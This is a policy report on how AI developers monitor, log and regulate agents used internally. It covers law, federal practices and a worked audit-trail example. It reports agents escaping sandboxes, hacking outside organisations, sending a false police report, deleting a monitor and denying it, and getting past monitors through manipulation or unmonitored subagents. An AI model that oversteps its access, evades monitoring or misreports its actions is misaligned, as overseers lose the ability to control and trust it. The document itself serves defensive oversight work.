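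Outside testers now have to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. Anthropic also asks them to give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told that it has no access may take that as evidence that whatever it reaches is fake. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions in tests and internal use, including the false report to the Philadelphia police, and cut live internet access from all its internal tests. Anthropic had not noticed the police report until four weeks after describing its wider monitoring.

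### Low risk, and the reasons for it

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in late July. In that test, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and attacked real targets. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it had not yet read the institute's transcripts.

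Those arguments assume a limit on what the models can do. To carry out a catastrophic plan in secret, a model would have to reason about it at length many times, and Anthropic expects its monitoring to catch it at least once. This could work even with modest sampling if the plan required thousands of steps. It works much less well if the model can plan without writing its thoughts down, or if its written thoughts sound innocent. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. thezvi also doubts the argument, because Anthropic failed to notice actual break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic monitors tests, but a model that hacks openly in a test where it was told to hack is a different case from one that hides a plan.

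METR reviewed the misalignment section of the report and published its assessment on 20 October. According to Diario TI, it agreed that the risk was low but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Outside testing in March and METR's October review both found that the monitoring had gaps and that an agent could avoid or mislead it too easily. METR (2026) nevertheless judged after the March test that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught a model that wrote notes like the human tester's.

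Anthropic had already conceded much of this in the August report, where it acknowledged that its monitoring did not reach all agents and was too easy to disable. It withheld the details from the public version. To address the coverage problem, it announced wider monitoring on 31 August, after the period the report covers. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree less about the present level of risk than about how much the safeguards reduce it. METR's explanation is more worrying for Anthropic, because a more capable model could remove the protection that limited capability provides, even if nobody weakened the monitoring.

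### Reviewing an action before or after it happens

Later review cannot prevent the first harm, but it can prevent a repeat. The package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems within about an hour, so a reviewer working days behind could only have helped with the clean-up. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and if those runs did not overlap, a reviewer who read the first in time could have stopped the rest. A monitor that watches during the run and alerts someone within minutes would have been too late to stop the first harmful command, but it could have cut short a run of 10 to 34 hours.

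Anthropic warns in *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for its customers' security chiefs, that with agents, "responses measured in days are too long". METR found roughly that delay in Anthropic's own human review.

Blocking actions disrupts work more than reviewing them later. The agent has to wait for each check, so in a hypothetical job of 1,000 actions, a two-second check adds 33 minutes. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the checker wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, it will interrupt about 63% of such jobs at least once, and if each block ended the task, most long jobs would fail. In a later review, the same false alarm takes a researcher a few minutes to dismiss. A monitor that blocks actions therefore needs to raise fewer false alarms than one used for later review. Anthropic's new classifier looks for escapes and internet access rather than hacking in general, since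 blocking all hacking would have stopped the tests themselves.

A later reviewer also has more evidence, because it can read the whole run, including the result of each action. It can return to old transcripts once somebody knows what to look for, as Anthropic did when it found the January break-in. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic reports that it caught several compromised customer accounts this way, and rud.is describes Anthropic's plan to keep customer data from its most capable models for 30 days to look for such attacks.

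Anthropic already uses some preventive controls in ordinary internal work. It puts its most autonomous agents in sandboxes or behind a blocking classifier, and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. The case for extending these controls gets stronger as agents get more permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. An agent with that access can cause an outage with one command, and a 0.2% sample would probably not include that command.

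## What laws and official guidance ask developers to record

OpenAI chose to leave its monitors off during the July hacking tests, and Anthropic chose to sample some of its internal traffic at 0.2%. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that affect developers' internal use of AI, but none requires a developer to keep a transcript of every internal session. The laws mostly require documents about risk, such as a safety plan, a regular summary or a report after a serious incident. The official text that comes closest to a logging standard is a set of voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026.

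| Instrument | Does it cover internal use? | What the developer records or reports | Who sees it | How soon | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, through risk assessments and incident reports | Safety framework, summaries of risk from internal use, critical safety incidents | The public sees the framework; the state sees the rest | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
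| New York RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly the same terms | The same, plus a registration | The same split | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Only if the system counts as high-risk | Automatic logs of events | The companies that supply and use the system; authorities on request | Companies keep logs for at least six months | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
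| EU Code of Practice | Partly | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None under the Code, but the Act's own fines apply |
| US key practices of October 2026 | Yes | Tamper-resistant logs and evidence from incidents | Affected parties; NIST and the NSA if the developer chooses | Public details as early as feasible | None |

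New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires developers to publish a report before deploying a model, but it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so the requirement doesn't cover models that stay inside the company.

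Other provisions do cover internal use. As Kwon and Casper explain, a developer's published framework must say how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of them every three months, though it may propose another reasonable schedule.

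SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A developer could therefore omit a deleted monitor from its summary unless it thought the deletion made such an event more likely. The state receives no underlying test data or raw incident logs with the summary, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in the law that lets the state independently check the developer's description.

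The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers deaths and injuries that result from tampering with model weights or losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In October 2026 the Astra agent removed a monitor and then denied doing so, which comes close to meeting this definition. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that one coding job did not show such an increase in risk, and the company makes that judgement first. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, which helps explain Mackenzie Arnold's view that no state law clearly required a report.

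The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which gives a company with poor monitoring an advantage, because it has no duty to report incidents it never notices. If the false report to the Philadelphia police had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic's 15 days would have started only after the 72 days in which it noticed nothing. A duty to keep and examine records would remove that advantage, but SB 53 doesn't impose one.

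SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send those who use it monthly updates on its investigation. The protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably cover someone on a safety team who saw managers dismiss an alert, but perhaps not the engineer whose agent triggered the alert.

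New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this, including the undefined word "extensively". According to Kwon and Casper, it has no equivalent whistleblower protection, but it requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The state can see from the register which companies it should hear from, but not which models they use internally. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

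Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's account of its internal use with the underlying records, which neither California nor New York provides for. But the auditor can check only records that still exist. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days, the auditor can read about 8% of the year's sessions, and the company knows in advance roughly which month they will come from.

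### The European rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that people can trace situations in which a system became dangerous or changed substantially. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. A developer would therefore need these logs if it used its own model to screen job applicants, but usually not if it used an agent to edit its monitoring code.

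The six-month minimum retention period is still a useful benchmark. It would have preserved the evidence in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, but would have been too short for the January break-in that Anthropic found in August.

Whether the Act covers internal use more generally is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system is "placed on the market or put into service". On a broad reading, a model that a company uses only to build its next model is still in development, so the Act doesn't apply. Kwon and Casper favour a narrower reading, drawing on Matteo Pistillo's analysis of the Act. On this reading, the exclusion ends once employees rely on the system for real work, because Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use". Article 2(6) separately exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.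 Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers, for example, a model made for safety experiments, but not an agent that speeds up commercial development.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it is weaker for general-purpose models, the kind that power these agents. The Act's scope provision mentions such models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper address this with Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.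 A developer could cite the exemption for internal processes and a regulator the rule for systemic-risk models, and a recital isn't binding in the way an article is. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

The dispute matters much more for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion than for the two October cases, which involved models OpenAI had already released. Where the model is used may matter even more, because a company's own use counts only if it takes place in the EU. A company could keep an unreleased model on machines in California and let only staff there use it.

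The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. Detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of the model's capabilities, are due only when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model kept inside the company, regulators mainly receive the safety framework, a high-level description of the developer's procedures.

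The Code goes further than the state laws on insider threats. Its security appendix asks signatories to guard against theft and sabotage by insiders, including the models themselves. It calls for background checks on people who could access unreleased weights and for sandboxes around the models.

The Code also has the most developed rules on incident records. Signatories report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They keep the related documents for at least five years. Because a cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, the Code could cover intrusions that California's definition leaves out. The retention rule doesn't cover routine transcripts, in which someone might later find an incident that everybody missed.

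### Ten practices for agents that leave their task

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly recommended ten practices for developers. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because the Trump administration has adopted that term.

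CISA describes the guidance as aimed particularly at agents that developers have not yet deployed and that have reduced safeguards, and at "other high-risk, non-public systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though others who deploy such agents may also find it useful. Everyday coding by employees is therefore peripheral to the guidance, although both October cases arose from such work.

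NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. An agent that sends an unauthorised message to an outsider can meet this definition without hacking anything, so the Philadelphia police report would probably qualify. An agent that removed a monitor without being asked to would probably qualify too. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

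"Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. If an employee directs an agent to copy model weights, or an outsider hides malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has older guidance, and not a control incident. The division makes sense in principle, but a developer often can't tell whether an agent was misaligned or following someone's instructions until it has read the transcript, so it needs the same records for both.

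The ten practices are far more specific about logging than any of the laws. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's analysis, summarises them. Under these practices, developers should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. They should also monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and make sure that agents can't interfere with the monitors or the logs. The transcripts from the Hugging Face case would not have met the logging standard because they had missing times and false entries.

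The agencies recommend limiting agents' network access to a strict allowlist of destinations, blocking everything else, and routing permitted access through a monitored gateway. The gateway produces a record that the agent doesn't write, like the door records at Seabrook. It also needs protection, as the takeover of OpenAI's package server showed, and the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, and watching for any route by which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

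After an incident, developers should preserve whatever the investigation needs, which may include model weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, sandbox and network logs, and records of actions that the system rejected. Rejected actions show what the agent was trying to do, and a log of only successful actions would omit them. Keeping the weights would let investigators rerun the model, which the outside team in the Hugging Face case could not do.

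People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the model being investigated. The Hugging Face investigation, which relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, would not have met that standard.

Developers should also have a policy for shutting agents down if monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting them, a developer should check that monitors, logs and network limits work, and confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's July repair of its package server would have failed such a check. The developer should then record who decided to restart and what risk remained.

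In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the monitoring practice leaves out the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection is a good one. He recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, which would have helped investigators in July, when many agents shared one set.

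He also objects that the document is written for developers and not for the organisations their agents break into. It does call for developers to notify those organisations and share timelines and transcripts with them. That helps only once the developer knows what happened, and he notes that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Nobody can fine a developer for ignoring the practices, but the law firm expects courts to use them as a benchmark for what a reasonable developer would do. It also expects the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The prediction about courts is plausible, though no court has yet used the practices this way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering how its guidance on log management should change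 for AI.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An outside auditor could still improve on a company's own account of its monitoring, but the auditor's checks will depend on which records the company chooses to keep.

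Several bills in Congress would turn parts of this into law. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits scaled to a developer's revenue and resources. A new official in the Commerce Department could license independent organisations to examine developers' practices and how they respond to risks they detect. Licensing matters because developers could otherwise choose lenient auditors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for refusing.

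The Senate bill *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) dates from 21 July. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS) reports a later bill on AI risk management and security from Mark Warner and two other Democrats. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This could weaken the requirements for internal use, because a federal law that covered only releases might remove California's quarterly summaries without replacing them.

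The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, wants to require independent audits and to make developers report when they lose control of an agent or a critical safeguard fails. Her framework would also give auditors a right to the access they need to investigate serious incidents, which OpenAI's embedded evaluators have only by agreement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that Congress's approach to AI is still unclear and that the states may move faster.

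### Three gaps, tested against a year of incidents

Kwon and Casper (January 2026) mainly argue that lawmakers borrowed their approach from product regulation. Cars and drugs are developed first and then released, and legal duties are tied to the release. But an AI system that helps build its successor is in development and in use at the same time, which they say leads to three gaps.

A law that applies only to deployed models can miss a powerful model that a company uses internally for years. The clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply would take effect only when the model leaves the company. California and New York avoid this gap by explicitly mentioning internal use, but they don't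 specify how much use counts as extensive.

These requirements can also miss gradual changes between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that passes an assessment in January and then changes every day through further training and new tools. It would go through about 90 versions between quarterly summaries. Both state laws and the EU Code also require updates after significant changes, but the developer decides which changes are significant and might not count any of the 90 small ones.

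The last gap is that regulators lack information. A regulator can demand records only from a company it knows the law covers. To know that, it needs facts about computing power, capabilities and internal use that only the company has. An internal system has no outside users, so the regulator can't learn these facts from outside the company.

The incidents of 2026 partly contradict this last claim. Hugging Face noticed its intruder without OpenAI's help, so outsiders can detect an internal system when it breaks into their computers. They don't always do so, since at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. According to TechRadar, developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. Kwon and Casper's argument holds well for the other half, which stayed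 inside the company, as in both October cases. Outsiders know about those because the companies chose to disclose them.

The October practices deal best with scope. Whether something counts as a control incident depends on what the agent did, whatever the company calls the phase of work. This is close to Kwon and Casper's suggestion that duties should follow what a system does. The practices improve less on timing. Developers should assess the risks before starting a training run, test or deployment, but one assessment can cover several runs, and the company's own leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable. For information, the agencies invite developers to report to NIST and the NSA, but a developer with something to hide can decline. The Illinois audits address this gap most directly because they don't depend on an incident or an invitation, but they are more than a year away.

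Kwon and Casper also argue that reporting duties need credible penalties to work. For a company just over California's $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum is 15 times as high, and because it is set at 3% of annual revenue, it rises as the company grows.

### Cost and confidentiality

Objections to stricter duties mostly concern cost and secrecy. Trump put the cost objection most strongly, writing in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Kwon and Casper take a milder version seriously, noting that continuous oversight costs more the closer it is, that regulators would need experts who can interpret what they see, and that a rule treating every experiment as a deployment could discourage useful research.

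The strength of this objection to a duty to keep records depends on what the duty requires. Reading transcripts costs more than storing them, so a law could require complete storage and leave the developer some choice over how much to analyse. Preserving model weights and whole test environments after each incident would cost more, but under the practices developers would do this only as far as necessary for an investigation.

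Confidentiality is the harder problem, because a transcript of internal research may contain the methods a company most wants to keep from competitors. A regulator that collects such transcripts becomes a target for spies and may have to release them under transparency laws. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns as legitimate but answer that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals can check secret information without publishing it. Inspectors could also read the records on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, so there would be no second copy to steal. The main weakness of that arrangement was that OpenAI set the terms, and a legal right of entry would fix this.

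Employees also have an interest in confidentiality, because full transcripts record everything they ask an agent to do. The law firm advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident happens. It also advises them to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the reports stay legally privileged. This is normal advice for a client who may be sued, but it means the company can refuse to show those reports to an organisation its agent broke into.

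## An audit trail for sensitive internal AI work, worked through

None of these laws or guidelines itemizes the records a developer should keep when an agent does a single sensitive job. The example below does this for an invented job. An engineer at an AI company wants an agent to repair the program that loads training examples for the company's next model, because the program crashes whenever it reads a damaged file. The repair is ordinary programming, but the program also filters out examples of earlier models cheating, so a careless change could teach the next model to cheat.

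### From the request to a refused change

At 9:10 on a Monday, the engineer asks for access. Her request names her as the human sponsor, the person who is responsible for the agent's work. It also states the job's purpose, the files the agent needs to change and the time the job should end.

The person responsible for the training code, who works in another team, approves the request at 9:40. An authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, then creates a grant. The grant allows one agent, running on one version of one model, to change the loading program and run tests until six that evening. It doesn't allow the agent to change the filter or start a training run.

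The agent begins at 10:00. At 10:45 it starts a subagent, another agent that works under its direction, to write tests. The subagent gets its own identity, a recorded link to its parent agent, and no permission that the parent lacks. Developers can easily overlook these sessions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, the monitors missed subagents' calls entirely. Changing a single setting could also make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored.

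At 11:30 the agent submits its repair, and the code's owner reads and approves it. The server stores the approval with a hash of the code, a short string of characters computed from the text that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Ten minutes later, the subagent finds a damaged file that still causes a crash. It adds four lines that let the loading program carry on when any step fails, including the filter. The gate that admits new code to the training system compares the new code's hash with the approved one and blocks the change because they don't match.

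Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why an approval has to cover the exact content. In an invented case, an agent emails a document to an outside address after a user clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the authorisation server holds no permission for that recipient and attachment. The click shows only that something happened in the agent's own interface under the user's account, and a log that the agent writes is weak evidence that a person agreed. Zhao also notes that a draft internet standard for agents requires a record of the requested action but not of details such as the recipient. If the log of the training job recorded only what that standard requires, it could show that someone approved a code change without showing which one.

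Requiring approval for every command would probably make the control worse, because people who face hundreds of requests start approving them without reading. Zhao prefers one permission for a limited batch of actions, which a reviewer can still check. In the training job, the code's owner makes two decisions, one about the agent's access and one about the finished change.

### The records and who writes them

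Every record has the same job number, so a reviewer can follow the job from one system to another. The last column of the table shows where each practice comes from.

| Record | Fields | Written by | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access request | Human sponsor, purpose, files and tools needed, planned end | Access system | Aviation: test flights for a stated purpose in an assigned area |
| Permission grant | Sponsor, agent identity, model version, permitted actions, expiry, approver | Authorisation server | Nuclear: access that lapses unless a manager renews it |
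| Session start | Agent identity, any subagent and its parent, model version, version of the agent's software, instructions | The system that starts agents | None |
| Actions | Time, exact command, target, result, any refusal, reasoning text | The agent's software and, separately, the network gateway and host computer | Aviation: continuous recording. Nuclear: comparison of two records |
| Outputs | Code change and its hash, other files, data sent elsewhere | Version control and the network gateway | Nuclear: comparison of two records |
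| Approval of the output | Approver, hash of the exact version, time | Authorisation server | Nuclear: the two-person rule |
| Monitor status | Monitor version, start and stop times, last action examined, all alerts, including false ones | Monitoring system | Nuclear: alarm records and weekly alarm tests |
| Review | Evidence, finding, repairs, reviewer, person who closed the case | Case system | Nuclear: the corrective action programme. Aviation: a halt to deletion and protection for honest mistakes |

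Neither industry has a good precedent for the subagent's identity, because operators and pilots cannot start copies of themselves. The monitor status also needs more detail than "on". A monitor produces no alerts if it has stopped working or if it has found nothing, so the record should show the last action the monitor examined.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar set of fields for each action, and adds the version of any automatic rule that allowed it, the documents the agent had read, and hashes of the software it was using. If the agent in this example had taken the idea of ignoring errors from an old design note, the list of documents could help a reviewer find the note and correct it before another agent read it.

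Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the agent's reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and property concerns, and the company that supplies the model may forbid customers to log it. The last reason does not apply to a developer that uses its own model. The joint US practices of October include keeping the reasoning, and Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. The Mythos 5 incident showed that reasoning can also mislead a monitor, so it belongs in a separate field.

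### From the alert to a closed case

The refusal has kept the bad change out of the training system, but another record shows a wider gap in monitoring. Every few minutes, a program compares everything running on the company's computers with the list of monitored sessions. It finds that the subagent has been running unmonitored since 10:45, because the company set up monitoring only for sessions that people start. The program opens a case and prevents any of the job's records from being deleted.

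An investigator who does not report to the head of training takes the case. She reads both transcripts, checks them against the gateway's log and the computer's record of commands, and talks to the engineer. The engineer had told the agent that the loading program "must never stop". The investigator concludes that this was an honest mistake, and that the subagent applied a loose instruction to a safeguard the engineer had not thought about.

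The company extends its monitoring to subagents. The investigator also searches six months of earlier changes for the same pattern and finds one made before the gate existed. The training team restores the filter there and works out which examples went unfiltered. The case stays open until a colleague starts a harmless test subagent and confirms that the monitor examines its actions. Nine days after the job, a manager outside the training team closes the case and signs to accept any remaining risk, including the risk from a model that has already trained on some of the unfiltered examples.

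### Making changes to the log detectable

The case is only as good as the log, and an agent or employee with something to hide may try to edit it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, || joins the two, and H is the function that turns the result into a new hash. The hashes shown are invented and much shorter than real ones. Suppose someone alters the second of these entries so that the gate appears to have accepted the change.

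| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant expires at 18:00 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Gate refuses the subagent's change | a904 | 3fd2 |
| 3 | Investigator opens a case | 51bb | e86a |
| 4 | Manager closes the case | c03d | 19f7 |

The third and fourth records have not changed, but their hashes have, because each hash depends on the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this linking of hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

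Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry, recalculate every later hash and leave a consistent chain. Someone outside the system must therefore hold a copy of the latest hash. If an outside auditor received c03d on the day the case closed, a log that now ends in 19f7 must have changed. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, others must still trust a company that runs its log entirely within its own systems.

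Sending the hash out uses little bandwidth. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute adds up to about 46 kilobytes a day, and the hash doesn't reveal the records. The interval matters because an intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the last hash was sent. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log, nobody can rely on new entries, though the older ones remain protected.

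The outside holder could be an auditor, a regulator or a timestamp service. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 recorded events. They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. For internal audit, they think a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough. That may satisfy the company's own auditors, but it won't persuade a regulator who suspects the company itself.

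### Finding one entry among ten million

A simple chain is slow to check. To prove that an old entry belongs to a log of 10 million, the company would have to supply every record after it, about five million on average. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In a log of eight entries, the computer hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two and the two into one, called the root. An auditor who already has the root needs only three other hashes to check entry 3: those for entry 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. If combining these with the hash of entry 3 gives the same root, entry 3 belongs to the log.

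Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 10 million entries needs 24 doublings, since 23 reach only about 8.4 million, so a proof for one entry takes about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a chain, while their tree needed three kilobytes. Such trees already protect the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, and *Right to History* (2026) puts the number of certificates in the billions.

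A small proof also protects confidentiality, because the company can show an auditor the refused change without revealing the other 9,999,999 entries. But somebody has to ask for proofs, because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log. They also stress that an auditor must check that today's log still contains yesterday's. Otherwise a company could show different versions of its history to different people.

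### Events that never reached the log

Neither a chain nor a tree can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the subagent had found a way to change the training code without creating an entry, every hash would still match. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's software and making the software falsify its own record in 28 runs. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14, and the chain passed its check all 28 times.

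Dai and colleagues then compared each record with a ledger kept outside the agent's software. The ledger held every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, using records the researchers had not seen when they finalized their rules, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had interfered with it.

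These runs lasted seven minutes at most, and the agent's software could not reach the ledger or get around it. A developer can't assume such isolation, since OpenAI's agents took over the server that was supposed to control their access. The results still support spending money on an independent record before cryptography. In the training job, that record comes from the gateway and the host computer, so different people should administer them and no agent should have permission to change them.

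### Ten million sessions and a hundred serious ones

The training job produced a clear signal, but most alerts will be less clear. Suppose the company has 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 contain something serious. A screening model detects 90% of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. An investigating model then examines the flagged sessions. It recognises 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones.

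| | Serious sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the screening model | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Passed on by the investigating model | 81 | About 100 |
| Passed on if monitoring covers 85% of sessions | About 69 | About 85 |

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in 100 alerts from screening is real, because harmless sessions outnumber serious ones by almost 100,000 to one. After the investigating model checks these alerts, nearly half of those that remain are real. Removing most of the false alarms also makes human review feasible. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes monitoring systems that pass on tens of cases a week for human review. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost four years to get through the alerts from screening alone, but less than four weeks for the 181 that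 remain after investigation.

With 85% coverage, the company misses about 31 serious sessions. Fifteen are never monitored, the screening model misses eight or nine, and the investigating model dismisses about eight. A perfect screening model would recover fewer sessions than the 15 that could be caught if the company monitored all of the work.

The calculation multiplies the rates together, which assumes that the failures are independent. In practice, they may be connected in several ways:

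- Serious sessions may be concentrated where there is no monitoring, either because an agent has started work there or because a thief has chosen it. If half of the 100 were in the unmonitored 15%, the company would find about 40 instead of 69.
- A harmless session that looks suspicious to one model will often look suspicious to the other. If the investigating model wrongly passed on 20% of the screening model's false alarms, people would face about 2,000 of them instead of 100.
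- An agent's excuse may work especially well on an investigator that reads its reasoning. If the investigating model recognised only half of the serious sessions it received, the company would find about 38. Charnock and colleagues report that simple manipulative instructions reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors in METR's March test, even when METR had warned the monitor about them.

The 100 sessions may also resemble one another. If they all come from one fault in one model, the company may find nearly all of them or almost none, and 69 is only an average over many such situations. To measure some of these connections, which separate tests of each model would miss, a developer can send staged incidents through the whole system, from the start of a session to a person's decision, and count how many a person correctly recognises.

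### Who reads the records

The training team should answer questions about its work but should not decide which alerts about it matter, because it has deadlines to meet and may have written the instruction that caused the problem. A security or safety team should decide, and someone outside that team should also review its performance. In many large companies, internal audit does this kind of review. Its staff are usually employees, but they report to the board instead of the managers whose work they examine.

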